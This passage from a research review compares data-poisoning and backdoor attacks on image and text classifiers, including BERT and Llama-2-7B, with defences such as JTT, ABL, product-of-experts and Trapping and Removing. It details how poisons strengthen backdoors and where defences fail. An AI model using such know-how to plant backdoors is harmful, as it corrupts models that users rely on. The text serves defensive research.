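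The ideal case differs from ordinary training because the legitimate examples in E still get a hundredfold weight, which reduces the poisons' share of the total weight on Waterbirds from 1% to about 0.1%. So the comparison shows that extra weight on the poisons strengthens the backdoor, but it does not measure how much worse JTT is than plain ERM.

The study compares JTT with ERM only for the label-flipping attack. On CelebA with 2% poisons, the attack succeeded 46.8% of the time under JTT and 0.3% under ERM. JTT's worst-group accuracy was 48.2%, hardly better than ERM's 45.6%, so the attack also removed most of JTT's benefit. With 0.05% poisons, the success rate was 0.1% under both.

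The gradient-matching result on Waterbirds is weak evidence. With five target images and three runs, 20.0% is three successes out of fifteen and 13.3% is two, so the rates differ by one success. A repeat with 100 targets gave 8.6% and 5.6%. The attacker made these poisons from waterbirds on land, and JTT selects nearly all of that group anyway, which explains the 100% selection rate.

### When the boost is large

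The boost varied widely with the attack and the network. On Waterbirds, the backdoor's ASR under JTT was 3.5% at a poisoning rate of 0.4% (about 19 images), 20.4% at 1% and 59.8% at 2%. The ASR at the 2% rate had a standard deviation of 45.9 points over three runs, so the network evidently learned the backdoor in some runs and not in others. With a ResNet-50, the ASR at the 1% rate was 70.6%, which Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues attribute to the network's greater capacity.

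They suggest that ASR was much higher on CelebA because the dataset is larger and more varied. The number of distinct poisons probably matters too. One percent of CelebA is about 1,600 images, and many copies of 47 images are a poor substitute for 1,600 different ones.

The choice of images to poison made the clearest difference. On CelebA, poisons made from any of the three large groups gave an ASR between 91% and 98%, but poisons made from blond men gave 0.1%. ERM already tends to classify blond men as not blond, so when the attacker gives them that label, the first network's predictions probably match it for many of them, which keeps those images out of E. An attacker can avoid this without knowing about the groups, since poisoning random images from one class gave an ASR of 90.7% or 97.3%, depending on the class.

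Changing JTT's settings did not solve the problem. Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues varied the first stage from 40 to 200 epochs, and ASR stayed between 17.7% and 45.7%. Reducing λ from 100 to 20 raised ASR to 66.6%, which surprised them. Poisons make up about 12% of E whatever λ is, so with λ = 20 they are still about 8% of the training set. This remaining share explains why a smaller λ gives little protection, but not why ASR rose.

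Other methods use different signs of difficulty to select examples, such as disagreement between several networks, or between an early-stopped network and a fully trained one. Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues expect these methods to select poisons too, because measures of difficulty tend to give similar results. They tested one more method, AFR, which gives hard examples more weight when refitting a network's last layer. With 1% label-flipping poisons, the attack succeeded 14.4% of the time under AFR and 5.3% under ERM.

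### A theorem about loss thresholds

Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues also give a theoretical argument that a loss threshold cannot separate poisons from minority examples. It concerns a task with two classes and one spurious feature with two values. For each group (y, a), where y is the label and a is the value of the spurious feature, let p_{y,a} be the average probability that the first network gives to the correct label. The attacker takes images from a group and flips their labels. On these poisons, the average probability of the assigned label is

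p*_{y,a} = 1 − p_{y,a}

Let p_m be the highest of the group averages, so that it belongs to the group the network has learned best. They assume that p_m is greater than p*_{y,a} for every group, on the grounds that a realistic attacker can add only a few poisons. Lemma 4.1 then states that poisons made from the best-learned group have a lower average probability than any legitimate group:

1 − p_m < p_{y,a} for every group (y, a)

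Suppose the network gives the correct label an average probability of 0.95 on landbirds on land and 0.30 on waterbirds on land. Landbirds on land with flipped labels then get an average probability of 0.05 for their assigned label, so they look harder than the waterbirds on land, which are the real minority group.

The lemma only rearranges its assumption, since p_m > 1 − p_{y,a} and 1 − p_m < p_{y,a} are the same inequality. The assumption would fail if the network were confidently wrong about nearly the whole minority group, for example if it gave the correct label an average probability of 0.03 on waterbirds on land. A small number of poisons does not rule this out. On CelebA the assumption seems to hold. The reported average losses without poisons are 0.07 on men without blond hair and 1.90 on blond men, which imply average probabilities of at least 0.93 and 0.15. These add up to more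 than 1, as the assumption requires.

Theorem 4.2 moves from averages to individual examples. Let μ_p be the average probability of the assigned label on the poisons and μ_c the average on a legitimate group, and let both have the same standard deviation σ. For any ε between 0 and 1, if

σ ≤ √(1/√(1 − ε) − 1) · (μ_c − μ_p)/2

then a random legitimate example has a lower loss than an independently drawn poison with probability greater than 1 − ε.

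The proof uses the midpoint between the two averages, which is d = (μ_c − μ_p)/2 from each. The legitimate example has the lower loss whenever its probability is above the midpoint and the poison's is below it. By Cantelli's inequality, which limits how often a variable falls far to one side of its average, each of these events has a probability of at least d²/(d² + σ²). Because the two draws are independent, the probability of both events is at least the square of this bound. The condition on σ makes the square at least 1 − ε.

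### Testing the assumptions

The poisons in the theorem have flipped labels but no trigger, so the theorem describes the label-flipping attack and applies to a backdoor only while the first network ignores the trigger. Once the network responds to the trigger, the probability of the assigned label rises and p* is no longer 1 − p. JTT's 98.5% selection rate suggests that the first network on Waterbirds had not reached that point. The theorem does not cover clean-label attacks.

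Equal standard deviations are unlikely, because poisons from the best-learned group will mostly have probabilities close to zero, while a minority group usually contains both easy and hard images. The proof does not strictly need equal values, since the same steps work with two different values of σ, but the larger one then limits the result. The independence assumption is harmless, as it only means drawing the two examples separately.

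The main difficulty is that σ must be very small. With averages of 0.05 and 0.30, σ can be at most 0.029 for a 90% guarantee and 0.080 for a 50% guarantee. If a network were confidently right about 30% of a group and confidently wrong about the rest, σ would be about 0.46. The poisons may still have higher losses in that case, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues call this an impossibility result, but it only rules out upweighting every example with a loss above a single threshold. JTT does this, since with two classes a misclassified example is one with a loss above ln 2. If nearly every poison has a higher loss than nearly every legitimate example, a defender could add a second threshold, upweighting examples with moderately high losses and leaving out those with the highest. This would fail if the losses of poisons and minority examples overlapped, but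 the theorem's conditions exclude a large overlap.

The experiments are therefore better evidence than the theorem. They include a real trigger and show directly that JTT selects the poisons.

### Deleting the hard examples instead

A defender who cares only about the backdoor could delete JTT's error set instead of upweighting it. On the poisoned Waterbirds set, this would remove 8% of the training images, including all but about one of the poisons and 95% of the waterbirds on land.

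Some poisoning defences make a similar trade. Yang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman (2022), in *Not All Poisons are Created Equal*, describe one called EPIc, which deletes outliers during training. It compares examples by their gradients, which describe how each example would change the network:

1. Train normally for a few epochs.
2. In each class, choose a set of central examples (medoids) so that every example has a medoid with a similar gradient.
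3. Assign each example to its nearest medoid, and delete every medoid to which no other example belongs.
4. Continue training, and repeat the last two steps every few epochs.

On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, EPIc reduced the success rate of the gradient matching attack from 45% to 1%, while accuracy fell from about 95% to 90%. It reduced the success rate of Sleeper Agent, a backdoor attack with no visible trigger in the training images, from 78.5% to 11.6%, while accuracy fell from 94% to 88%.

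Yang and colleagues also found that the gradient-matching poisons that made the attack succeed did not have the highest loss. Deleting the highest-loss examples removed more clean images and left too many of these poisons. So clean-label poisons are not always hard to learn, and JTT's perfect selection rate on Waterbirds probably depended on the attacker choosing the hardest group.

Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues ran EPIc on their poisoned datasets and found that it deleted nearly all of the poisons, but also most of the smallest legitimate group. To measure the damage, they compared it with a version that never deleted minority examples and one that deleted them as early as possible. These are the worst-group accuracies:

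| Dataset and attack | Minority protected | EPIc as designed | Minority deleted early |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, backdoor | 59.0% | 55.8% | 50.7% |
| Waterbirds, label flipping | 59.1% | 55.3% | 48.1% |
| Waterbirds, gradient matching | 50.2% | 43.5% | 44.3% |
| CelebA (10% sample), backdoor | 54.8% | 40.5% | 34.8% |

The backdoor's attack success rate was at most 0.3% in all three versions, so protecting the minority examples did not restore the backdoor. Average accuracy changed by little more than a percentage point, so it did not reveal the damage.

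The large drop on CelebA comes from an experiment on a random tenth of the dataset, which contains only about 150 blond men. The drop with EPIc shrank as the sample grew, from 14.3 points with 10% of the data to 9.2 with 20%, 3.9 with half and 2.3 with all of it. The 2.3-point drop is smaller than the variation between runs. EPIc seems to do the most harm when a minority group has few members in absolute terms.

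Deleting minority examples also makes a spurious correlation stronger, because those examples contradict it. A defence that deletes outliers is therefore a poor candidate for the exchange of methods that Liu and colleagues propose.

Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues saw a similar pattern in federated learning, where some servers guard against malicious workers by discounting unusual updates. Taking the median of the workers' updates instead of the mean left average accuracy unchanged but lowered worst-group accuracy by 23.7 points.

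### Combining the two kinds of method

A defender who wants both low ASR and high worst-group accuracy might let EPIc find the poisons and JTT help the minority groups. Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues tried this on Waterbirds with the backdoor attack. They ran EPIc first, and then removed every example it had flagged from JTT's upweighted set. The longer EPIc runs, the more examples it flags, so they stopped it at three different epochs:

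| EPIc | Worst-group accuracy | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Not used | 78.0% | 20.4% |
| Stopped at epoch 3 | 76.5% | 14.8% |
| Stopped at epoch 5 | 73.4% | 6.7% |
| Stopped at epoch 7 | 42.3% | 0.9% |
| Flags only the poisons (hypothetical) | 81.4% | 0.5% |

Getting ASR below 1% lowered worst-group accuracy by more than 35 points, because by epoch 7 EPIc had also flagged most of the minority examples. Stopping at epoch 5 is a more reasonable compromise. It cut ASR by two thirds and lowered worst-group accuracy by 4.6 points, which is within the variation between runs. But the attack still worked on one input in fifteen.

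The last row shows that the two goals do not inherently conflict. A method that could tell poisoned examples from minority examples would achieve both. The test covers only one combination on one dataset, so it does not show that every combination fails.

They also tried STRIP, a defence that inspects each input to the trained model. It relies on a backdoored model staying unusually confident about a triggered input even when other content is mixed into it. On a model trained with JTT, no threshold caught the triggered images without also flagging clean ones. Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues think that strong regularization is part of the reason, since it leaves the model unsure about most inputs. If so, JTT can make a backdoor harder to detect as well as stronger.

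### Telling wrong labels from rare groups

A literature search up to late 2026 found no direct reply to this study, and no later method of this kind whose developers had tested it on triggered poisons. Accidental labelling errors cause much the same problem, however, and *Label Noise Robustness for Domain-Agnostic Fair Corrections via Nearest Neighbors Label Spreading* (2024) points out that mislabelled majority examples can dominate the error set. If 10% of the labels on Waterbirds were wrong, for instance, there would be about 455 mislabelled images from the two large groups, compared with 240 genuine counterexamples.

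That paper corrects the labels first, using the labels of similar examples. This might work on backdoor poisons before the network represents the trigger, because the nearest neighbours of a poisoned landbird would then be ordinary landbirds with correct labels. Once the network represents the trigger, the nearest neighbours may be other poisons with the same wrong label. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (Jo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found a related weakness in a nearest-neighbour correction, which did much worse when the errors were concentrated in minority groups.

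Jo and colleagues' method, POTER, weights training examples by comparing the training set with a small reference set instead of using the loss. The reference set has correct labels and group labels, and minority groups have most of the weight in it. For each training example, POTER computes a score f, which is high if giving the example more weight would move the training data away from the reference set and low if it would move the data towards it. The example's weight is proportional to exp(−f/τ), where τ controls how sharply the weights differ. A mislabelled example should resemble few reference examples with the same label, so it gets a low weight even though its loss is high.

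They report better worst-group accuracy than earlier methods under several kinds of label noise. Random labelling errors on Waterbirds would mostly label landbirds on land as "waterbirds", and these examples are the same as the backdoor poison except that they lack its white square. The results are therefore encouraging for poisons whose trigger barely affects the features that POTER uses for its comparison. They are less encouraging for clean-label poisons, which actually belong to the class they are compared with.

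*Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) also relies on a trusted set with group labels. It weights training examples by their estimated effect on that set, and it gave nearly all mislabelled minority examples weights close to zero. The method might not downweight poisoned examples, however. If the trusted set contains no triggered images, learning the trigger does not increase the loss on it, so only the harm that the wrong labels do to predictions on ordinary images would lower the poisons' weights.

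Two other methods need no trusted set for this step. Zeng, Greenewald and Lee (2022), in *Outlier-Robust Group Inference via Gradient Space Clustering*, cluster examples by their gradients to find minority groups and outliers at the same time. Poisons that share a trigger and a wrong label could plausibly form their own cluster and be mistaken for a minority group. However, EPIc, which also uses gradients, treated most backdoor poisons and most waterbirds on land as isolated points.

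In *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, Kumar (2026) waits until the first network has fitted the whole training set and then blurs every image. If blurring changes the predicted label, the method treats the image as a minority example, on the theory that the network memorized it instead of applying a general rule. In a single run on Waterbirds, the method flagged about 70% of the minority images and at most 7.3% of either majority group. Upweighting the flagged images raised worst-group accuracy from 57.3% to 80.8%.

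For a backdoor, the outcome would probably depend on whether the trigger survives blurring. A network that has fitted the poisoned data uses the trigger as a general rule for classifying triggered images. A large white square would survive moderate blurring, so the prediction would stay the same and the poisons would get no extra weight. Blurring would destroy a faint, fine-grained trigger, and the prediction would change back to the true class. The method would then give the poisons extra weight and strengthen the backdoor, as JTT does.

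## Models that learn the shortcut first

JTT gives extra weight to the examples that a network learns last. Several backdoor defences instead treat the examples learned first as suspect. A trigger is usually one simple pattern that always comes with the same label, whereas pictures of cats vary a lot, so a network might well learn the trigger before the task. A network that stops training early, or is too small to learn the task properly, would then learn little except the trigger. The defender can use such a network to find the poisoned examples or to train a second network not to rely on the trigger.

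### Anti-Backdoor Learning

In *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, Li, Koren and colleagues (2021) trained a small network on CIFAR-10 under each of nine attacks, with 10% of the images poisoned each time. The average loss fell faster on the poisoned images than on the clean ones in all nine cases, and in six the loss on the poisoned images was almost zero after two epochs. This loss fell faster under stronger attacks.

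Deleting the images with the lowest loss is an obvious response, but they found it ineffective. Some poisoned images still have a high loss, and a few attacks succeed with only 50 or 100 poisons. If training goes on for more than about 20 epochs, many clean images have a low loss too. Their method, Anti-Backdoor Learning (ABL), therefore tries to widen the gap first, and then uses the images it catches to undo the backdoor:

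1. For the first 20 of 100 epochs, train normally on every image whose loss is above a threshold γ = 0.5, which corresponds to a probability of about 61% for the image's label. If an image's loss is below γ, train the network to *raise* it.
2. Isolate the 1% of training images with the lowest loss.
3. For the remaining 80 epochs, minimize (average loss on the other 99%) − (average loss on the isolated 1%).

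Step 1 keeps the loss of clean images near the threshold. According to Li and colleagues, poisoned images end up below it because their loss drops so much faster. The shape of the loss function may be another reason. Training acts on the network's logits, the scores that it converts into probabilities, and it pushes the logit of an image's label with strength 1 − e^(−ℓ), where ℓ is the loss. The strength is 0.39 at a loss of 0.5 but only 0.01 at a loss of 0.01, so training hardly pushes an image back toward the threshold once its loss is far below it.

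Step 3 can outweigh the poisons that ABL fails to isolate, even when they far outnumber the isolated ones. With 5,000 poisons among 50,000 images, ABL isolates at most 500 of them and keeps training on at least 4,500. But the objective subtracts one average from another, so the 500 isolated images count as much as the other 49,500 together. If all 500 are poisons, the push away from the target label is about eleven times as strong as the push towards it, since poisons make up only 9% of the larger set. The ratio falls to 2 when half the training set is poisoned and to 1.4 when 70% is.

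The experiments fit this rough picture. At a poisoning rate of 50%, ABL lowered the ASR of four attacks from 100% to between 5% and 27%. At 70%, two of the four still succeeded more than 60% of the time. At the usual rate of 10%, ABL lowered the average ASR over ten attacks from 97.7% to 7.7%, and clean accuracy rose slightly, from 83.6% to 84.8%.

### Causality-inspired Backdoor Defense

ABL uses a single network, which has to learn the backdoor before it can unlearn it. *Backdoor Defense via Deconfounded Representation Learning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduces Causality-inspired Backdoor Defense (CBD), which uses two networks instead. The first trains on the poisoned data for only a few epochs, so that it learns little besides the trigger. The second trains on the same data, with two changes that keep it from learning what the first network learned.

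One change penalizes the mutual information between the two networks' internal representations, which measures how much one representation reveals about the other. The other change gives each example a weight, which is higher if the first network has not yet learned the example. The "causality" in the name refers to the attacker's role as a confounder, a common cause that both puts the trigger in the image and sets the label. The trigger and the label therefore occur together, although neither causes the other.

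Zhang and colleagues report that CBD worked against six attacks. Both ABL and CBD did worse in later tests. In *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested them against ten attacks on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, and the average ASR was 28.2% with ABL and 34.7% with CBD. CBD removed a simple patch trigger (2.1% ASR) but did almost nothing against a trigger hidden in both the pixels and frequencies of the image (96.6%). Against a trigger that differs from image to image, ABL left an ASR of 94.2%, whereas Li and colleagues had found 18.5% with a smaller network.

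ABL can also lower accuracy when there is no attack, because it still isolates and unlearns 500 clean images. Li and colleagues measured a drop of less than one percentage point, but Zhu and colleagues measured a drop from 91.2% to 70.4%. Zhu and colleagues were promoting a rival method, but the gap still suggests that the effects of these defences depend on the network and the settings.

### Product of experts

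Product of experts (PoE) comes directly from research on spurious correlations, where it keeps language models from relying on shortcuts such as negation words. *From Shortcuts to Triggers* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) adapted it to backdoors in text classifiers.

Two models train together on the poisoned data. The main model is a full language model, in most of the experiments BERT. The weak model consists of only its first few layers, which should be enough to notice a trigger but not to understand a review. For each example, the main model gives every class a probability p and the weak model gives it a probability b. The training procedure combines them:

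p̂ = softmax(log p + β log b)

The softmax function turns scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by their sum. For class j, this gives

p̂ⱼ = pⱼ · bⱼ^β / Σₖ pₖ · bₖ^β

The method multiplies the two models' probabilities, and β controls how much the weak model counts. Training minimizes −log p̂ for the example's label and updates both models. After training, the defender discards the weak model and uses p alone.

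PoE protects the main model by changing its gradient. In ordinary training, the gradient on the main model's logit for label y has magnitude 1 − p_y, where p_y is the probability the main model assigns to y. In PoE, the magnitude is 1 − p̂_y, where p̂_y is the combined probability from both models. If the weak model is already confident of the label, p̂_y is close to 1 and the example changes the main model little.

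This table uses the attack from the first section, which inserts the word "mb" into positive film reviews and labels them negative. It assumes that β = 1 and that the main model gives each class a probability of 0.5. The first two rows show the situation PoE aims for, and the last two show what happens if the weak model has learned to classify sentiment instead of detecting "mb".

| Training review | Weak model's probability for the label | Combined probability | Push on main model | Push in ordinary training |
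|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned; weak model knows the trigger | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.50 |
| Clean; weak model is unsure | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Poisoned; weak model knows the content only | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| Clean; weak model knows the content only | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.50 |

As with JTT, the outcome of PoE depends on whether the first model has learned the trigger. If it has, as intended, a clean review affects the main model fifty times as much as a poisoned one. If it hasn't, a poisoned review has nineteen times as much effect as a clean one, and PoE strengthens the backdoor.

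The protection has to last as the main model improves. Suppose the main model has learned enough from clean reviews to give the triggered review a 0.9 probability of being positive, which is correct. Ordinary training would push the model towards "negative" with a strength of 0.9. In PoE, if the weak model gives "negative" a probability of 0.99, the strength is 0.083, and with β = 2 it is less than 0.001. However, a large β also reduces what the main model learns from clean reviews that the weak model finds easy.

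### Wrong labels and denoising

In the ordinary use of PoE, the examples that fit the shortcut have correct labels. For example, a sentence pair that contains "never" and is labelled a contradiction usually is one, so whatever the main model still learns from it is sound. In a dirty-label attack, the poisoned examples have wrong labels, so the little that the main model still learns from them pushes it towards wrong answers. These errors may also lower accuracy on clean inputs, particularly when there are many poisoned examples.

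Liu, Wang and colleagues therefore treat the poisons as label noise as well as a shortcut, and add a denoising technique to PoE. They call the result Denoised PoE (DPoE) and tried four versions:

- R-Drop passes each example through the main model twice, with different parts of the network randomly switched off, and penalizes the difference between the two predictions.
- Label smoothing replaces each label with a mixture of that label and a uniform distribution over the classes, so that the model has less reason to fit any label exactly.
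- Symmetric cross-entropy adds a second loss that treats the model's prediction as the truth and measures how far the given label departs from it.
- Re-weighting reduces the weight of examples on which the weak model is very confident. It is the only version aimed specifically at poisons.

They tested these on SST-2, a set of sentences from film reviews labelled positive or negative. The word and sentence attacks insert rare words or a fixed sentence into 5% of the training data. The syntactic attack has no fixed words at all. It paraphrases 20% of the data into a particular grammatical structure. The mixed attack uses all three types of trigger, also with 20% poisons. These are the attack success rates:

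| Training method | Word | Sentence | Syntactic | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 97.8% | 99.8% | 95.8% | 96.8% |
| PoE | 10.0% | 18.2% | 29.1% | 28.4% |
| DPoE, R-Drop | 6.1% | 12.6% | 23.0% | 12.7% |
| DPoE, label smoothing | 10.0% | 23.9% | 18.0% | 19.0% |
| DPoE, re-weighting | 7.0% | 15.2% | 14.7% | 20.0% |
| DPoE, symmetric cross-entropy | 10.1% | 25.9% | 30.5% | 26.3% |
| Ordinary training on clean data | 11.2% | 21.9% | 25.2% | 20.6% |

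The last row is the baseline for the others. A model that never saw a poisoned example still assigns the target label to some triggered sentences, partly because it makes ordinary mistakes (its clean accuracy is 91.2%) and partly because an inserted sentence or an awkward paraphrase can change how a review reads. Plain PoE does as well as this baseline against the word and sentence triggers, but its ASR is about four points higher against the syntactic trigger. Adding R-Drop removes that gap.

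Some of the figures are lower than for the model trained on clean data. Liu, Wang and colleagues take this to mean that DPoE also resists the changes in meaning that triggers introduce. It might equally mean that the main model has learned to predict the target label slightly less often when the trigger is present.

Denoising did not always lower ASR, and symmetric cross-entropy raised it slightly. Denoising more clearly improved clean accuracy on AG News, a set of news articles in four categories. With a word trigger, clean accuracy was 89.8% for plain PoE, 94.9% for PoE with R-Drop, and 94.5% for a model trained on clean data.

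The results on syntactic triggers are the most impressive. ONION, a defence that uses a language model to detect and delete out-of-place words, lowered the ASR of the word attack to 18.8% but that of the syntactic attack only to 93.3%, because a syntactic trigger has no odd word to delete. PoE assumes only that a weak model can learn the trigger, whatever its form. DPoE with R-Drop also worked on the much larger Llama-2-7B, where the three attacks succeeded 7.3%, 15.3% and 19.5% of the time.

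### Several triggers at once

One weak model may learn a rare word and miss a grammatical pattern in the same dataset. Graf, Liu and Chen (2024), in *Two Heads are Better than One*, therefore replace it with several weak models, in a method called Nested PoE. A small additional network, the gate, decides for each example how much each weak model should count. With gate weights g₁ to gₖ that add up to 1, the combined prediction is

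p̂ = softmax(log p + β (g₁ log b₁ + … + gₖ log bₖ))

The defender uses four weak models and prepares each one for a different type of trigger. To prepare a model, the defender takes a small set of clean examples, inserts chosen triggers into some of them, and trains the model to recognize which ones have a trigger. This requires trusted data and a guess about the types of trigger an attacker might use, but the defender doesn't need to know the exact trigger.

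Graf and colleagues also reran DPoE. Their fourth trigger is a writing style, and TREC is a set of about 6,000 questions in six categories. These are the attack success rates:

| Dataset and triggers | No defence | DPoE | Nested PoE | Nested PoE without preparation | Clean data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, syntactic only | 95.6% | 90.6% | 40.0% | 12.9% | 27.2% |
| SST-2, three triggers | 94.8% | 34.6% | 26.0% | 19.7% | 17.5% |
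| SST-2, four triggers | 90.0% | 53.7% | 44.7% | 69.0% | 16.8% |
| TREC, three triggers | 100% | 14.5% | 11.3% | 76.8% | 3.4% |
| TREC, four triggers | 86.2% | 85.2% | 10.8% | 70.2% | 6.4% |

Nested PoE did better than DPoE in every comparison, but with four triggers on SST-2 it still left an attack success rate of nearly 45%. Preparing the weak models helped a great deal on TREC but worsened the results in two of the SST-2 tests. Graf and colleagues suggest that what a weak model learns from the defender's triggers does not always carry over to the attacker's.

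The most worrying number is DPoE's 90.6% on the syntactic attack, because it shows that the method doesn't reliably remove syntactic backdoors. Liu, Wang and colleagues had reported 23.0% for the same method, dataset, trigger type and poisoning rate. The rerun was close to the original on the other two triggers (9.3% for the word and 12.5% for the sentence). Graf and colleagues do not explain the gap on the syntactic attack, and two of the three had worked on the original study. One possible cause is the choice of weak model size and β, which affect whether the weak model captures a subtle trigger. The defender has to choose both without being able to measure ASR. Liu, Wang and colleagues chose theirs on a substitute validation set drawn from the poisoned data.

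### Trapping and Removing

Zhu and colleagues apply the idea to images with a method called Trapping and Removing. They add a much shorter branch that runs parallel to the main network, from the image to the final classifier. For a ResNet-18, the branch has three convolutional blocks, one for each time the main network halves the resolution. Each block includes an attention step that emphasizes the most informative regions of the image. After training, the defender removes the branch and keeps the rest of the network.

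In the first few epochs, the short branch had a higher attack success rate (ASR) and a lower clean accuracy than the main network under each of the five attacks they examined. But when they trained both branches to the end on the classification loss alone, the main network also learned the backdoor, and the average ASR was 90.8%.

The method has two further parts. The first decides how much each branch contributes to the joint prediction on a given image, which is a weighted average and not a product as in PoE. The weights depend on entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is zero if a branch gives one class all the probability:

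w_main = E_main / (E_main + E_short)

The *less* certain branch gets the larger weight. Suppose that, with ten classes, the main network is completely undecided (entropy 2.30) and the short branch gives one class 99% and spreads the rest evenly (entropy 0.08). The main network then gets 97% of the weight. This helps with clean images, because the short branch learns some easy ones early and the weighting lets the main network learn them too. With equal fixed weights, the main network reached only 82.2% clean accuracy, versus about 90% with the entropy weights.

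For poisoned images, however, the same rule exposes the main network to exactly what it should not learn. The second part of the method, a set of four "decoupling" losses, is meant to prevent that:

- The first penalizes similarity between the two branches' internal features for the same image.
- The second rewards a difference between their predicted probabilities.
- The third pushes each branch's features away from the average features that the *other* branch had for the same label in the previous epoch.
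- The fourth keeps the short branch close to its own earlier averages, so that it does not lose the trigger once it has found it.

These start after one epoch, when the short branch should be ahead in learning the trigger. All four were necessary, since every combination that left one out failed against at least one attack.

With the full method, the average attack success rate (ASR) of ten attacks on CIFAR-10 fell from 94.5% to 0.4% on a ResNet-18, and clean accuracy fell by one percentage point to 93.4%. On CIFAR-100, five attacks had an average ASR of 0.01%. Training took about 27% longer than usual. Zhu and colleagues also tested attacks designed with knowledge of the defence, and their ASR stayed below 2%.

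These are the best results of any method in this family, but they can depend heavily on the size of the short branch. On CIFAR-10 with a small network, the standard branch of two blocks gave an ASR of 1.3% against WaNet, an attack that warps the image slightly. One block gave 81.7% and three blocks gave 80.4%. A defender who does not know the trigger cannot directly tell that the size is wrong, but the rule of one block per halving worked on several networks and gives some guidance.

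A network can stop assigning triggered images to the target class and still misclassify them. In one example from Zhu and colleagues, the short branch assigned a poisoned image to the target class with near certainty after training, while the main network was just as certain of a different wrong class. The decoupling losses reward disagreement with the short branch, so any class except the target will do. Measured by ASR, this is a success for the defence. *BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a large comparison of attacks and defences, therefore also reports the share of triggered inputs that the network assigns to their true class. When there are many classes, it is hard to infer this share from an ASR near zero.

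Zhu and colleagues argue that pretraining makes the task easier for defences such as DPoE than for their own. Attacks on text models usually poison the fine-tuning data. By then the model has already learned a great deal about language, and the trigger is new. As evidence, they compare the features of poisoned CIFAR-10 images in two ResNet-18s. The poisoned images lie in a fairly isolated region in the network pretrained on ImageNet, but are mixed with clean images in the one trained from scratch.

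Their tests on vision transformers, a different type of image network, also support the claim. When they fine-tuned a pretrained transformer on poisoned data, the size of the short branch hardly mattered: the attack success rate was between 0.07% and 2.7% for branches of one to nine blocks. However, they did not run DPoE on a network trained from scratch, which would test the claim directly.

### Are poisons learned early or late?

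All the methods in this section need a first model that has learned the trigger. JTT's first network, trained on poisoned data, had evidently not learned the trigger, because it misclassified nearly all the poisoned examples on both Waterbirds and CelebA. Li and colleagues saw the loss on most poisoned examples vanish within two epochs. Both studies included small patch triggers, so the kind of trigger does not explain the difference.

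A shortage of poisons alone cannot explain the difference. Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues used about 47 on Waterbirds, while Li and colleagues used 5,000, but the result on CelebA was the same as on Waterbirds with about 1,600 poisons. Li and colleagues also found that four of six attacks reached an ASR of nearly 100% with a poisoning rate of 0.5%, which is only 250 images.

The *share* of poisons fits better. It was 1% on both Waterbirds and CelebA and 10% in the tests of learning speed by Li and colleagues. Wu and colleagues measured the loss at several poisoning rates and found that networks learned the poisons faster when there were more of them or when the trigger was stronger. They also give a striking example with the label-consistent attack. At a rate of 5%, the 500 images that ABL isolated contained no poisons at all, and at 10% they were all poisons. (In a clean-label attack on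 ten equally large classes, 10% of the training set is the entire target class, so no image of that class is left without the trigger.)

Pretraining probably matters too, though in a different way from the one Zhu and colleagues describe. The networks in the JTT experiments started from ImageNet features, which already capture much of what is needed to recognize a bird. The clean task is then quick to learn, so the network no longer learns the trigger well before it. Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned three sizes of vision transformer on ImageNet with 1% poisons, or roughly 12,800 images, and no defence. ASR was 0.2% for the two smaller ones and 97.0% for the largest. With 10% poisons, it was at least 97% for all three. So a pretrained network can train on thousands of poisons without learning the backdoor if their share is small and its capacity is limited. Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues found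 a similar effect of capacity when they replaced the ResNet-18 with a ResNet-50.

This can be consistent with the claim that pretraining separates poisoned from clean images, because pretraining may make the trigger easier to isolate once there are enough poisoned examples for the network to learn it. DPoE's experiments, which used BERT and poisoning rates of at least 5%, would fall in that range.

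JTT also regularizes its first network so that it cannot fit every training example. This affects a poisoned group that makes up 1% of the data in the same way that a large ℓ2 penalty affects the waterbirds on land. The network can learn the trigger, as JTT's second stage shows on CelebA, but with so few poisons, learning it barely reduces the training loss.

Stopping time seems less important, at least on Waterbirds. The ASR stayed above 17% when the first network was trained for 200 epochs instead of 40. If the network had only needed longer to learn the trigger, the extra training should have taken the poisons out of the error set and brought the ASR close to zero. But stopping time is hard to separate from the number of poisons. In 40 epochs on Waterbirds, the network processed poisoned images about 1,900 times in total, while Li and colleagues' network did so 10,000 times in two epochs.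 On CelebA, a first network trained for only one or two epochs would also have processed fewer poisoned images than Li and colleagues' network.

The results most likely differ because the two groups of researchers studied attacks of very different strength relative to the training procedure. The trigger is the easiest thing to learn when the poison share is 10% and there is no strong regularization, but the network hardly learns it when the share is 1% and training uses pretrained features and strong regularization. When Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues left the poisons at normal weight, even the finished network barely had a backdoor, and the attack became strong only with the extra weight from JTT.

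Some attacks that succeed under ordinary training are not learned early, so methods like ABL can miss dangerous attacks as well as harmless ones. ABL could not remove the label-consistent backdoor at the 5% rate because it had isolated only clean images. Wu and colleagues also found that with the BadNets patch, the loss on poisoned training images was no lower than on clean ones, although the attack worked well on test images. They suspect that random cropping, a common way to vary the training images, sometimes cut off the small patch, leaving an image with a wrong label and no trigger, which is hard to learn. Li and colleagues mention an earlier study in which networks learned clean images first, and say that it covered only simple BadNets attacks. That does little to explain the conflicting results, because their own network learned BadNets attacks quickly.

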